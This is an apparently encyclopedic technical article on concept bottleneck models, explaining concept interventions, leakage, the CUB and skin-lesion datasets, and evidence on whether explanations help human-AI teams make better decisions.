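# Concept-based explanation in joint human-AI decisions and the oversight of classifiers

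## How a classifier can decide through named concepts

A classifier is a program that assigns one of several labels to an input, such as a species to a photograph of a bird, or "melanoma" or "benign" to a skin lesion. Concept-based explanation, a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, describes what a classifier does in terms of features that a person would recognise, such as "striped chest" for a bird or "streaks" for a lesion. Most current classifiers are neural networks that go straight from the input to the label, so a person who doubts the label can do little except accept or reject it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named features, called concepts, and then computes the label from that list. A person who spots a wrong entry can correct it, which may change the label.

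The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers tried it on faces and animals, but networks trained end to end soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for deep networks and gave it its present name. Much of the motivation comes from medicine. According to *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), clinicians hesitate to use even accurate melanoma detectors when they cannot check how the program reached its answer. The paper also gives an overview of the field's datasets, based on 123 papers published since 2020.

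### The two parts and their training

The first part of the model, the concept detector g, takes the input x and returns one number per concept, usually between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the concept is present. The second part, the label predictor f, takes those numbers and returns the label, so the whole prediction is y = f(g(x)). In the plain design, the input affects the label only through these numbers, hence the name "bottleneck".

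A classifier that decides through named concepts can be small. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built one that tells two sparrow species apart with six concepts. A ready-made network turns the photograph into a vector, six simple yes/no classifiers each read one concept from the vector, and a logistic regression combines the six answers. The input doesn't have to be an image. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that a system has the same structure when a language model answers a fixed list of questions about a case, which serve as the concepts, and a rule maps the answers to an action.

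Developers need examples with both concept labels and a final label to train the standard form of the model. Koh and colleagues distinguish three ways of using these examples.

In independent training, the developer fits g to predict the concepts from the input and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true concept values. The developer combines the two only when the model goes into use, and f then receives g's imperfect predictions instead of the true values it was trained on.

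Sequential training fits the detector g first and then fits the label predictor f on g's outputs, so f can adapt to the mistakes g tends to make.

Joint training fits both parts together by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. The weight λ sets how much the concept labels count. When λ is near zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer need not mean anything. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, training can move a concept prediction away from its concept label whenever that reduces the label error. This is one source of leakage, in which the concept predictions contain information about the label that the true concept values do not.

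The choice affects more than accuracy, since Koh and colleagues found that it also changed how well the models responded to corrections.

### Overwriting a concept

A concept intervention replaces chosen entries of g(x) with other values and runs f again, with nothing else in the model changed. When the new values are meant to be the true ones, the intervention is a correction.

Take a constructed lesion classifier with three concepts: streaks, dots and a regular pigment network. Its label predictor computes a score, the logit, as

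logit = −2 + 2.5 × streaks + 1.5 × dots − 1 × regular network,

and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns the score into a probability of melanoma. For one lesion the detector returns 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. A clinician looks at the image, sees streaks, and sets that entry to 1.

| | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
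| Streaks | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Dots | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Regular network | −1 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Logit | | | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Melanoma probability | | | about 0.44 | about 0.85 |

With a cut-off at one half, the label changes from benign to melanoma. In a linear predictor like this one, a correction moves the logit by the weight times the change in the concept, here 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. Raising dots from 0.9 to 1 would have moved it by only 0.15 and would not have changed the label. The result would be the same if the clinician were mistaken and the lesion had no streaks, because f uses whatever value it receives.

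Two of the invented weights have the same signs as their counterparts in a real model. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a lesion classifier on eight dermatological concepts and found that irregular streaks counted towards malignancy and a typical pigment network towards a benign lesion. Regular dots also counted towards a benign lesion, so "dots" in the example has to mean irregular dots.

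Many label predictors take unbounded scores rather than the probabilities used in the example, so there is no obvious number to enter when overwriting the score for a concept that is present. Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent, a choice they call ad hoc.

An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model without changing the lesion itself. The concept also doesn't have to cause the label. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling does not cause arthritis but occurs with it, so correcting the swelling value can still improve the predicted grade. People can also enter values they do not believe to be true to see how the prediction would change. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which changing a black bird's size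 from medium to large changes the prediction from "crow" to "raven". A person can also supply a concept before the model processes the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who first tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

In much of the research, a program takes the place of the clinician in the example. It looks up the dataset's own concept labels and writes them into g(x), a procedure best called simulated correction.

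### Explanations to read and explanations to act on

Many methods report concepts but do not let anyone change the label through them. The best-known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which is designed for networks that are already trained. An analyst collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures, then records the network's internal activations for both. A linear classifier separates the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the vector for "striped". For each zebra picture, the method computes whether the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score would rise. Since a random set of pictures also yields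 a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose TCAV scores do not differ reliably from one half.

The method needs no retraining and works for any concept an analyst can illustrate, an advantage over a bottleneck model, whose developers fix the list of concepts in advance. It can show that stripes matter to how a network recognises zebras. But a clinician who thinks the network has missed the streaks on one lesion has no concept value to correct. Koh and colleagues explain that even when some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, nobody knows how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes. Concept values read from a standard network can also be less accurate. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to a standard bird classifier, the probes got 9 per cent of concept values wrong, against 3 per cent for the bottleneck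 models.

Users can change a classifier's decision by correcting its concepts only if the classifier computes the label from those concepts, as a bottleneck model does. Training a network to predict concepts does not guarantee this, because developers can give it two separate outputs, one for the concepts and one for the label, and train both. The screen would show a list of concepts beside a diagnosis, just as it would for a bottleneck model, but editing the list would not change the diagnosis. The two models differ only in how the concepts and label are connected inside the network, which users cannot see.

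With some extra training, however, an existing network can be changed so that its label depends on named concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from the same concept vectors as TCAV, measure how far each input's activations point along them, and train a new linear label predictor on those measurements alone. The result, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, reuses a finished network but computes the label from concept scores. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) goes further and fine-tunes the black box itself so that its output responds to concept interventions. Whether people can only read a network's concepts or also use them to change its label therefore depends on how the label is computed.

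### Vectors for concepts and channels around them

Only one number per concept reaches f. If the list lacks something the label depends on, f cannot recover it, and accuracy suffers. Two common modifications let more information reach f, and both change what a correction does.

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced, replace each number with a vector. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability p:

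concept vector = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).

The label predictor f takes the mixtures as input. If the model gives streaks a probability p of 0.1, the vector for streaks is one tenth "present" and nine tenths "absent". A clinician who sets p to 1 changes it to the "present" vector. Developers make such changes at random during training so that f learns to respond to them. The person still sees one probability per concept, but f receives more information because both vectors come from the image and can carry details of this lesion that the word "streaks" does not cover. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, object that the individual dimensions of such vectors have no readable meaning, so even a simple linear f no longer provides an explanation in terms of concepts.

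The other modification leaves the concepts as they are and adds a residual pathway, an unnamed channel from the input to the label predictor. In the hybrid version of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model, the developers freeze the concept part, then train a second predictor on the network's activations to make up for what the concepts miss. The model adds the two outputs. Suppose such a channel contributed −1.5 to the lesion classifier's logit. The logit would start at −1.75, and the clinician's correction would raise it to 0.25, a probability of about 0.56, compared with 0.85 in the plain model. The correction still adds 2, but the residual term offsets most of it, and the clinician can neither read nor edit that term.

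Koh and colleagues noted in 2020 that the channel may already respond to the streaks in the image. If it does, correcting the named entry counts the same evidence twice, and a clinician who sets streaks to 0 removes only part of their influence. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their residual mostly changed the prediction where the concept part was wrong, and they note that a developer can remove it to see what the model predicts from the concepts alone. They also concede that the residual may dominate the prediction when the concept list is too limited, which is when it is needed.

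### Where concept labels come from

Someone has to identify which training images show a concept such as streaks. Asking people to do this is expensive. Skirzyński and colleagues calculate that with m concepts, annotation costs m times as much. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reduced the cost by learning each concept from 50 pairs of images, with the concept present in one image of each pair and absent from the other. These images could come from a different dataset than the one used for the label.

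A second source of concepts is a vision-language model such as CLIP, a network trained to place images close to their descriptions in a shared vector space. The developer types "stripes" and uses the resulting text vector as the concept, without any labelled images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this good enough for everyday features like "red" or "thorns" but unreliable for clinical ones like "blue-whitish veil". For text, De Santis and colleagues had a large language model propose the concepts and then judge which ones each document contained. For depression, its concepts included hopelessness and sleep disturbances.

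Newer methods instead start by looking for concepts inside a trained network. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts recurring directions from the network's representation and has multimodal language models name and score them. Concept vocabularies made without annotators tend to be large and therefore tiring to inspect. To address this, *AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts one at a time, choosing each to explain the bottleneck's current failures, and uses fewer concepts for easy inputs.

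With all these shortcuts, a score may not measure the concept it is named after, and high accuracy does not show that it does. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones, and a label predictor could still reach high accuracy because the random scores kept enough of the original information to predict the label. A clinician who corrected the "streaks" score in such a model would be changing a number that does not measure streaks.

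### The bird and skin datasets

Two kinds of data recur throughout this research. The first is a collection of bird photographs known as CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues published in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* (2011). It holds 11,788 images of 200 species, each with 312 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Among the papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed for their overview, 72 use CUB, more than three times as many as use any other dataset.

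The attributes came from single crowdworkers with no expertise in birds, and one might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the attributes by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes shared by at least ten species. Many later papers follow them. As a result, a young or female bird receives the typical values of its species whatever the photograph shows, so a simulated correction on CUB takes its "true" value from the species, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Koh and colleagues replaced values only for visible body parts and still called their results optimistic. Skirzyński and colleagues add that correcting a bird's attributes has no clear practical stakes.

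Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *SkinCon*, labelled 3,230 clinical photographs from one collection and 656 from another with 48 terms that dermatologists use to describe lesions to each other, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer". Two dermatologists drew up the list and one did the labelling. Only 22 of the terms occur in at least 50 images of the larger set. Independent dermatologists agreed with the labels 94 per cent of the time, but this may overstate how reliable the labels are. In a sample of 323 images, the labeller ticked about 3.4 of the 48 terms per image, so if the figure counts every term, ticked or not, someone who ticked nothing would have matched the labeller about 93 per cent of the time.

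Two smaller sets concern melanoma. Derm7pt (Simon Fraser University's *7-point criteria evaluation Database*) contains over 2,000 images, both clinical and dermoscopic (taken through a skin magnifier), annotated with a seven-point checklist for malignancy. PH2 has 200 images and seven attributes. Their concepts, such as pigment network and streaks, are close to those in the lesion example. Skirzyński and colleagues class the concepts in both sets as subjective.

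## The argument for letting people correct concepts, and what counts as a better decision

The case for concept corrections rests on a division of labour. The model weighs the evidence, and a person repairs the evidence where the model has misread it. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur on a knee X-ray is really an artifact. She changes the entry, and the model computes a new arthritis grade. Whether the new grade is better than the old one, and whether she would have done as well without the model, depends on several things the example takes for granted. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

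1. The listed concepts carry what the label depends on.
2. Replacing a wrong concept value with the true one moves the label prediction in the right direction.
3. Where a person overrules the detector on a concept, the person judges it better than the detector does.
4. The person's attention goes to the concepts that matter for the case at hand.
5. People use the control when they should, and they weigh the revised prediction well.

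Therefore, letting people correct concepts leads to better decisions.

All five hold to a degree. An incomplete list of concepts can still support many useful corrections, and a clinician can identify streaks reliably but pigment networks poorly. The conclusion also does not specify what the decisions are supposed to be better than, which matters a great deal.

### What speaks for each premise

In parts of medicine, specialists had listed the relevant concepts before anyone built a model. Koh and colleagues note that radiologists use joint-space narrowing and bone spurs directly to grade osteoarthritis. A model that reads those features correctly therefore has much of the information a radiologist would use. In fields without such a list, the developer has to guess which concepts to include.

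A true correction should help because the label predictor has learned how concept values relate to labels. But Koh and colleagues say the predicted concepts must align with the true ones, which they estimate by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data. If the "bone spur" score is often wrong, they would not expect corrections to give meaningful results. They add that a skewed held-out set can hide the problem, because a detector that relies on an accidental cue may score well on it.

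The person only has to see whether there are streaks, so they don't need to be a better diagnostician than the model. When the person and the detector disagree about a yes/no concept, exactly one of them is right, so corrections improve the list on average if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements they act on. Someone who is less accurate than the detector overall can therefore improve the list by making corrections only when sure, and a more accurate person can fail to improve it by changing the entries they understand least. To separate seeing features from knowing the label, Skirzyński and colleagues built a test task in which people can check the body parts of fictional robots at a glance but can't easily tell which of two types a robot belongs to.

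It matters which concepts a person checks, because some affect the label much more than others. In the lesion example, correcting "streaks" changed the label, but adjusting "dots" would not have. Checking all 112 concepts in the usual bird models would probably take a birdwatcher longer than identifying the bird.

Finally, letting people edit concepts has no effect if nobody does it, and people can misjudge a revised prediction even after a good correction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Correcting concepts makes it easier to wrongly assume independence. For example, a clinician who enters "streaks" and then treats the higher melanoma probability as a second opinion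 counts the same streaks twice.

### Other ways of combining a person and a classifier

With label-only advice, the clinician sees only "benign." If she disagrees, she has to trust her own diagnosis over the model's without being able to tell where they differ. A concept model lets her compare its judgments with hers on each concept. She may find that they match on dots and pigment and differ only on streaks, which she can settle by looking again.

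A heat map colours the regions of an image that most influenced the label. This can expose gross errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mentions a lung-cancer classifier that highlights an artifact outside the lung, which would make any radiologist suspicious. But a heat map doesn't identify what the model detected in those regions. If the coloured patch covers the streaks, the clinician still doesn't know whether the model responded to them or to something else in the same place. Even when she is sure the model is wrong, she can't correct it by editing the heat map.

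A classifier that defers whole cases labels the inputs it is confident about and hands the rest to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that the person must review each of those cases in full, whereas a concept model can have the person check one or two features and then label the case itself.

A system can also collect the two opinions separately and average them. ElephantBook, which recognises individual elephants in photographs, takes a weighted average of a neural network's similarity ranking and one based on expert input. Balloli, Beery and Bondi-Kelly (2024), in *Are They the Same Picture?*, object that the weight needs tuning to each user's expertise. They propose letting the user correct concepts inside the network instead. This removes the weight but still doesn't account for differences in expertise, because a concept model normally accepts a novice's correction just as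 it would an expert's.

Corrections are also limited to the concepts the developer chose. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues with identifying two sources of joint success, which are differences in the partners' information and differences in their abilities. A clinician who sees streaks more reliably than the detector has a different ability, and she can use it by correcting the streaks concept. If she knows that the lesion has doubled in size since spring, she has information the photograph lacks, but she can enter it only if the developer made growth a concept.

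### Who makes the final decision

People can correct concepts under two different arrangements. In one, the person supplies concept values and the model computes the label, which is final. A clinician might mark streaks as present, for example, but she does not make a diagnosis herself. In the other, the model's revised prediction is advice, which the clinician weighs against her own impression before deciding.

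Simulated corrections test only the case where the model computes the label. Balloli and colleagues say that their corrections achieve "human-AI complementarity", but they corrected a randomly chosen share of the concepts using values from the dataset. No one looked at the images, so there was no human score to compare with the combined one.

Most user studies test the advisory arrangement. In the experiments of Bogani and colleagues, for example, participants who could edit concepts saw the updated label and then made their own choice. The advisory arrangement is also more realistic where the law or professional ethics rules out automatic decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes such teams as ones in which the AI recommends and people remain accountable for the decision.

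The results can differ widely. Suppose that a clinician working alone labels 76 of every 100 lesions correctly and a concept model working alone labels 80 correctly. The table shows what happens to the 20 lesions that the model gets wrong.

| What happens | Lesions lost | Lesions still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| The model's label is wrong | | 20 |
| The deciding feature is not on the list | 5 | 15 |
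| True concept values would still give the wrong label | 3 | 12 |
| The clinician never checks the wrong entry | 3 | 9 |
| She checks it but misjudges it | 2 | 7 |
| She sees the error but does not edit the entry | 1 | 6 |
| She corrects it but disregards the revised label | 2 | 4 |

Corrections can also make correct labels wrong. Suppose the clinician enters false concept values for some of the other 80 lesions, which turns 4 correct labels into wrong ones, and overrules 2 more correct labels outright. She accepts the model's label in every other case.

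If the computed label stands, 80 − 4 + 6 = 82 labels are correct. If the clinician decides, she loses the 2 revised labels that she disregarded and the 2 that she overruled, which leaves 78. The model and the concept corrections are the same in both arrangements, but the pair does better than either member alone only when the computed label stands. When the clinician decides, she gets fewer right than if she had accepted the model's original label every time.

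### Four baselines

At 78 correct, the clinician improves on her own 76 and falls short of the model's 80. Researchers reserve the term complementary performance for a pair that beats both of its members:

accuracy of the pair > max(accuracy of the person, accuracy of the model).

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity by errors measured on the same task and dataset, and treats it as a yes/no property, so a pair at 81 would have it and a pair at 80 would not. The paper also notes that, with more than two labels to choose from, a pair may settle on one that neither member proposed at first. Concept corrections make something similar possible even with two labels. For example, a clinician and a model may each call a lesion benign when working alone, but when the clinician is asked about streaks, she sees them, and the recomputed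 label is melanoma.

Two further comparisons are needed to judge the concept design itself. One is with label-only advice from the same model, which separates the benefit of seeing and editing concepts from the benefit of having any advice at all. The other is with a black box, a classifier that goes straight from input to label. A developer who forces a model to work through a concept list may give up some accuracy, and corrections have to win it back. Skirzyński and colleagues measure this as

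Gain(f, f₀) = P[f(t(g(x), x)) = y] − P[f₀(x) = y].

Here t is the correction step, which returns the predicted concepts g(x) with some entries overwritten, y is the true label, and f₀ is the black box. Gain is the accuracy of the concept model after corrections minus the accuracy of the unaided black box. The formula measures the accuracy of f's output, so it applies when the model computes the label. When the person decides, the accuracy of their final decisions must replace the left-hand term.

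Suppose, to complete the constructed case, that the clinician reaches 77 with label-only advice and that a black box reaches 83.

| Baseline | Correct per 100 | Difference if the model computes the label (82) | Difference if the clinician decides (78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician unaided | 76 | +6 | +2 |
| Concept model alone | 80 | +2 | −2 |
| Label-only advice | 77 | +5 | +1 |
| Black box | 83 | −1 | −5 |

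A paper could truthfully report a success from several of these cells. Even the pair at 82, which is complementary, has a negative Gain.

The same thing happens with real models. On the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues gave a plain concept bottleneck model exactly the concepts that determine the label. Without corrections, the model was 84.5 per cent accurate, compared with 88 per cent for the black box. When a program could replace any number of concepts with their true values, accuracy rose to 92.0 per cent, a Gain of about 4 points over the black box. They then simulated an expert who judges each concept correctly 80 per cent of the time. With that expert's corrections, the model reached 86.0 per cent, which was 1.5 points better than without corrections but still 2 points below the black box.

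The right baseline depends on what would happen without the human-AI combination. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, grant that improvement over the unaided person is a useful measure where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. A clinic that must have a clinician sign every diagnosis gains from the move from 76 to 78. But they argue that when people speak of the potential of human-AI systems, they usually assume that the combination beats both the person and the AI alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two.

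### How explanations have fared in human-AI teams

Concept models are one way of explaining a classifier's output, and researchers have tested other kinds of explanation on people for years. Bansal and colleagues reviewed the promising early results and found that the studies shared a weakness: the AI was far more accurate than the participants. In one study, people judging the nutritional content of food scored 46 per cent alone, the AI scored 75 per cent, and the two together scored 74 per cent. With explanations, people came closer to the AI's accuracy, but they would have scored slightly higher by always accepting its answer.

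Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Each condition ended up with around 100 participants. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and some saw an explanation as well. The explanations were either highlighted passages or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

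Every kind of team achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, but the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, unaided participants scored 82 per cent, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89, and those who also saw highlights for the predicted label scored 88. Passages that one of the researchers had picked by hand did not significantly help either.

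Although the averages were flat, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved performance on the AI's mistakes by 5 per cent compared with showing only the AI's confidence, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to be wary.

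The experiment shows that an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, and a tidy list of concepts might do the same. It is not direct evidence against concept corrections, because the participants saw highlighted text, which is close to a heat map, and could not correct anything.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in a meta-analysis. They report Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in units of the standard deviation. Human-AI combinations performed much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). This gap was slightly larger on tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

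Relative skill made a large difference. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI scored 73 per cent both on detecting fake hotel reviews and on classifying bird photographs. People scored 55 per cent on the reviews and 69 with the AI's help, compared with 81 and 90 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. That knowledge would have mattered because the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they examined.

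Concept models could still help in dermatology, where the classifier may well be the better diagnostician, because correcting a concept may call on a different skill. A clinician correcting "streaks" may be better than the detector at spotting streaks even if she is worse than the classifier at diagnosis. If the model then computes the label, each does the part it is better at. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designs of this sort, though they found only three experiments that had assigned people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether such designs help. The advantage would also shrink in the advisory arrangement, where the clinician's weaker diagnostic judgement would again affect the final decision.

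More recent meta-analyses have not changed the general picture. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that people classified better with explained AI support, but the explanations were not the decisive reason. The type of explanation made little difference, but a study's risk of bias affected the result. Haag (2026) pooled data from 4,589 participants and compared explained AI support with unaided decisions. That comparison on its own cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

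The largest update is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), from the team that wrote the 2024 paper. AI agents found, screened and coded the studies, producing 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI's own score, the combinations again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

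Two of the secondary findings give more support to concept models. Studies that divided the labour between person and AI showed larger gains over people alone, and their combined results also compared better with those of the stronger partner working alone. Studies with explanations also showed larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 result. The explanation finding is weaker support, because if explanations make people accept more advice and the AI is usually right, people will score higher than they would unaided without getting any better at catching its errors. The analysis is also exploratory and can't show cause. The human checks covered 30 papers at each stage. The selection rules excluded simple classifiers, so the results apply to most concept bottleneck models only by analogy.

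### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the crowdworker experiments with Bansal, offered a theory of why explanations so often fail. Most explanations describe how the AI arrived at its answer, but a decision-maker needs to verify that the answer is correct, and an explanation helps to the extent that it makes this easier. They illustrate this with a maze. If the AI answers only that a path exists, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall.

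They compared this theory with 29 published results. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow verification. Of those, 21 showed no complementary performance. In the other 3, the teams beat both the person and the AI, but so did teams without explanations. In the 5 results where the explanation did allow verification, including the maze, the team beat both the person and the AI.

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were published. At least one entry is open to dispute. They count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as complementary, but Bansal and colleagues had listed what appears to be the same experiment among those where the AI alone did better than the human-AI team.

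In their account, an ordinary explanation can fail to help people in two ways. The AI may be wrong for a believable reason, so nothing looks wrong. Or it may be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason then rejects a correct answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time.

Concepts might do better on both counts. "No streaks" is a claim about the image, and a clinician can check it without knowing the diagnosis. If it is false, the reason for the wrong label no longer looks believable. She can then correct that one entry, keep the others, and have the model recompute the label instead of starting again. Fok and Weld allow that partial verification can be enough. They expect that highlighting nine-tenths of the path through a maze would still help people solve it.

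A concept list has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the AI really reached its answer, or editing it would not change the label. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness hardly matters when an explanation is used for a single decision. For example, a path drawn through a maze is good evidence however the AI came up with it.

Confirming that the concepts are correct also doesn't confirm that the label is. Fok and Weld describe a harder maze with three exits, where the AI names the nearest one and draws the path to it. Even if the path is valid, the viewer can't tell whether that exit is the nearest without seeing how long the other two paths are. They predict that such an explanation would not help. A clinician who has confirmed every entry on a concept list can be in the same position. She knows that the model recorded the streaks, dots and pigment network correctly, but not whether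 these three features are enough for a diagnosis or whether the model weighs them correctly. If the label is wrong because the list omits the decisive feature, she will find no error, and she may trust the label more than before.

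## Whether the listed concepts carry enough information

A concept list is complete for a task if anyone who knew the true value of every concept could work out the label. The conditional entropy H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about the label Y, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the true concepts C, so it is 0 for a complete list. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call a list incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0.

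H(Y | C) is easy to calculate for a toy task in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). Three hidden numbers, independent of each other and as likely to be positive as negative, generate each input. The label is "yes" if at least two of them are positive, and the three concepts record whether each number is positive. Together the concepts determine the label, so H(Y | C) = 0. If the third concept is dropped, the remaining two agree half the time, and the label is still certain. The other half of the time they disagree, and the label depends on the missing concept, so it is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", which is one bit of uncertainty. H(Y | C) is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, and the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75 per cent.

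Espinosa Zarlenga uses a slightly different test, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which is met when the input X contains almost no information about the label Y that the concepts C lack. The two tests can give different results when the label is partly random. If dermatologists sometimes give identical lesions different diagnoses, no list of concepts can bring H(Y | C) to zero, but a list can still capture all the information about the diagnosis that the photograph contains.

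On either test, completeness depends on the list and the task, not on the model a developer then trains. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that the list is artificially complete in the standard version of the CUB bird data, because majority voting gives each species its own concept profile. Few real tasks have such a guarantee, because developers rarely know in advance everything the label depends on.

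### When a score contains more than its concept

Leakage, by contrast, is a property of a trained model. The detector's score for streaks may contain information that the plain fact of streaks does not. Espinosa Zarlenga writes Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of concept i and Cᵢ for its true value, and distinguishes two forms:

- task leakage, where I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the score tells more about the label than the true concept does;
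- inter-concept leakage, where I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so the score tells more about some other concept than the true concept does.

When a list is incomplete, joint training can lower the label error by encoding the missing information in the scores of the listed concepts. In the toy task, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model with only two of the three concepts and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Predicting the label from the true values of those two concepts gives an AUC of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. A developer who checked only the model's accuracy would not have noticed that a concept was missing.

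Leakage can occur even when the list of concepts is complete. With all three concepts listed, each concept's score still predicted the other two concepts somewhat better than chance. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit for a missing concept didn't reliably help either, since the unit picked up that concept in only some runs.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had already found signs of leakage in models that graded arthritis from knee X-rays. They trained models on one concept at a time and compared them with an oracle that received the concept's true value. A model that estimated the concept from the X-ray should have done no better than the oracle if both used only that concept. But across ten concepts, the jointly trained models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 in the arthritis grade, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. When all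 ten concepts were used together, the oracle's error was only 0.16, against 0.42 for the joint model, so the full list came close to determining the grade.

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that developers should train the two parts separately, so that the detector never learns from the label. In their results, though, sequentially trained models still did slightly better than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, a difference they treated as negligible. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that separate training is not enough. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a detector for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values could not distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the detector's scores told odd from even with 69 per cent accuracy, where guessing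 would give 50.

This happens because the scores are probabilities. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the "is a 4" score varies even among images that contain no 4, and that variation gives information about which digit an image shows. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes most of this variation, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could together capture a surprising amount about the image.

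Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) argued, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, that correcting a leaky concept can also change the hidden information stored with it, with unpredictable effects on the label, and that a person reading the concept scores can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Their model predicts concepts one after another, so that each prediction can take the earlier ones into account, and sends information missing from the list of concepts through a separate residual pathway. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) instead add a training penalty when a concept's representation holds information irrelevant to that concept.

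### Robots with a known labelling rule

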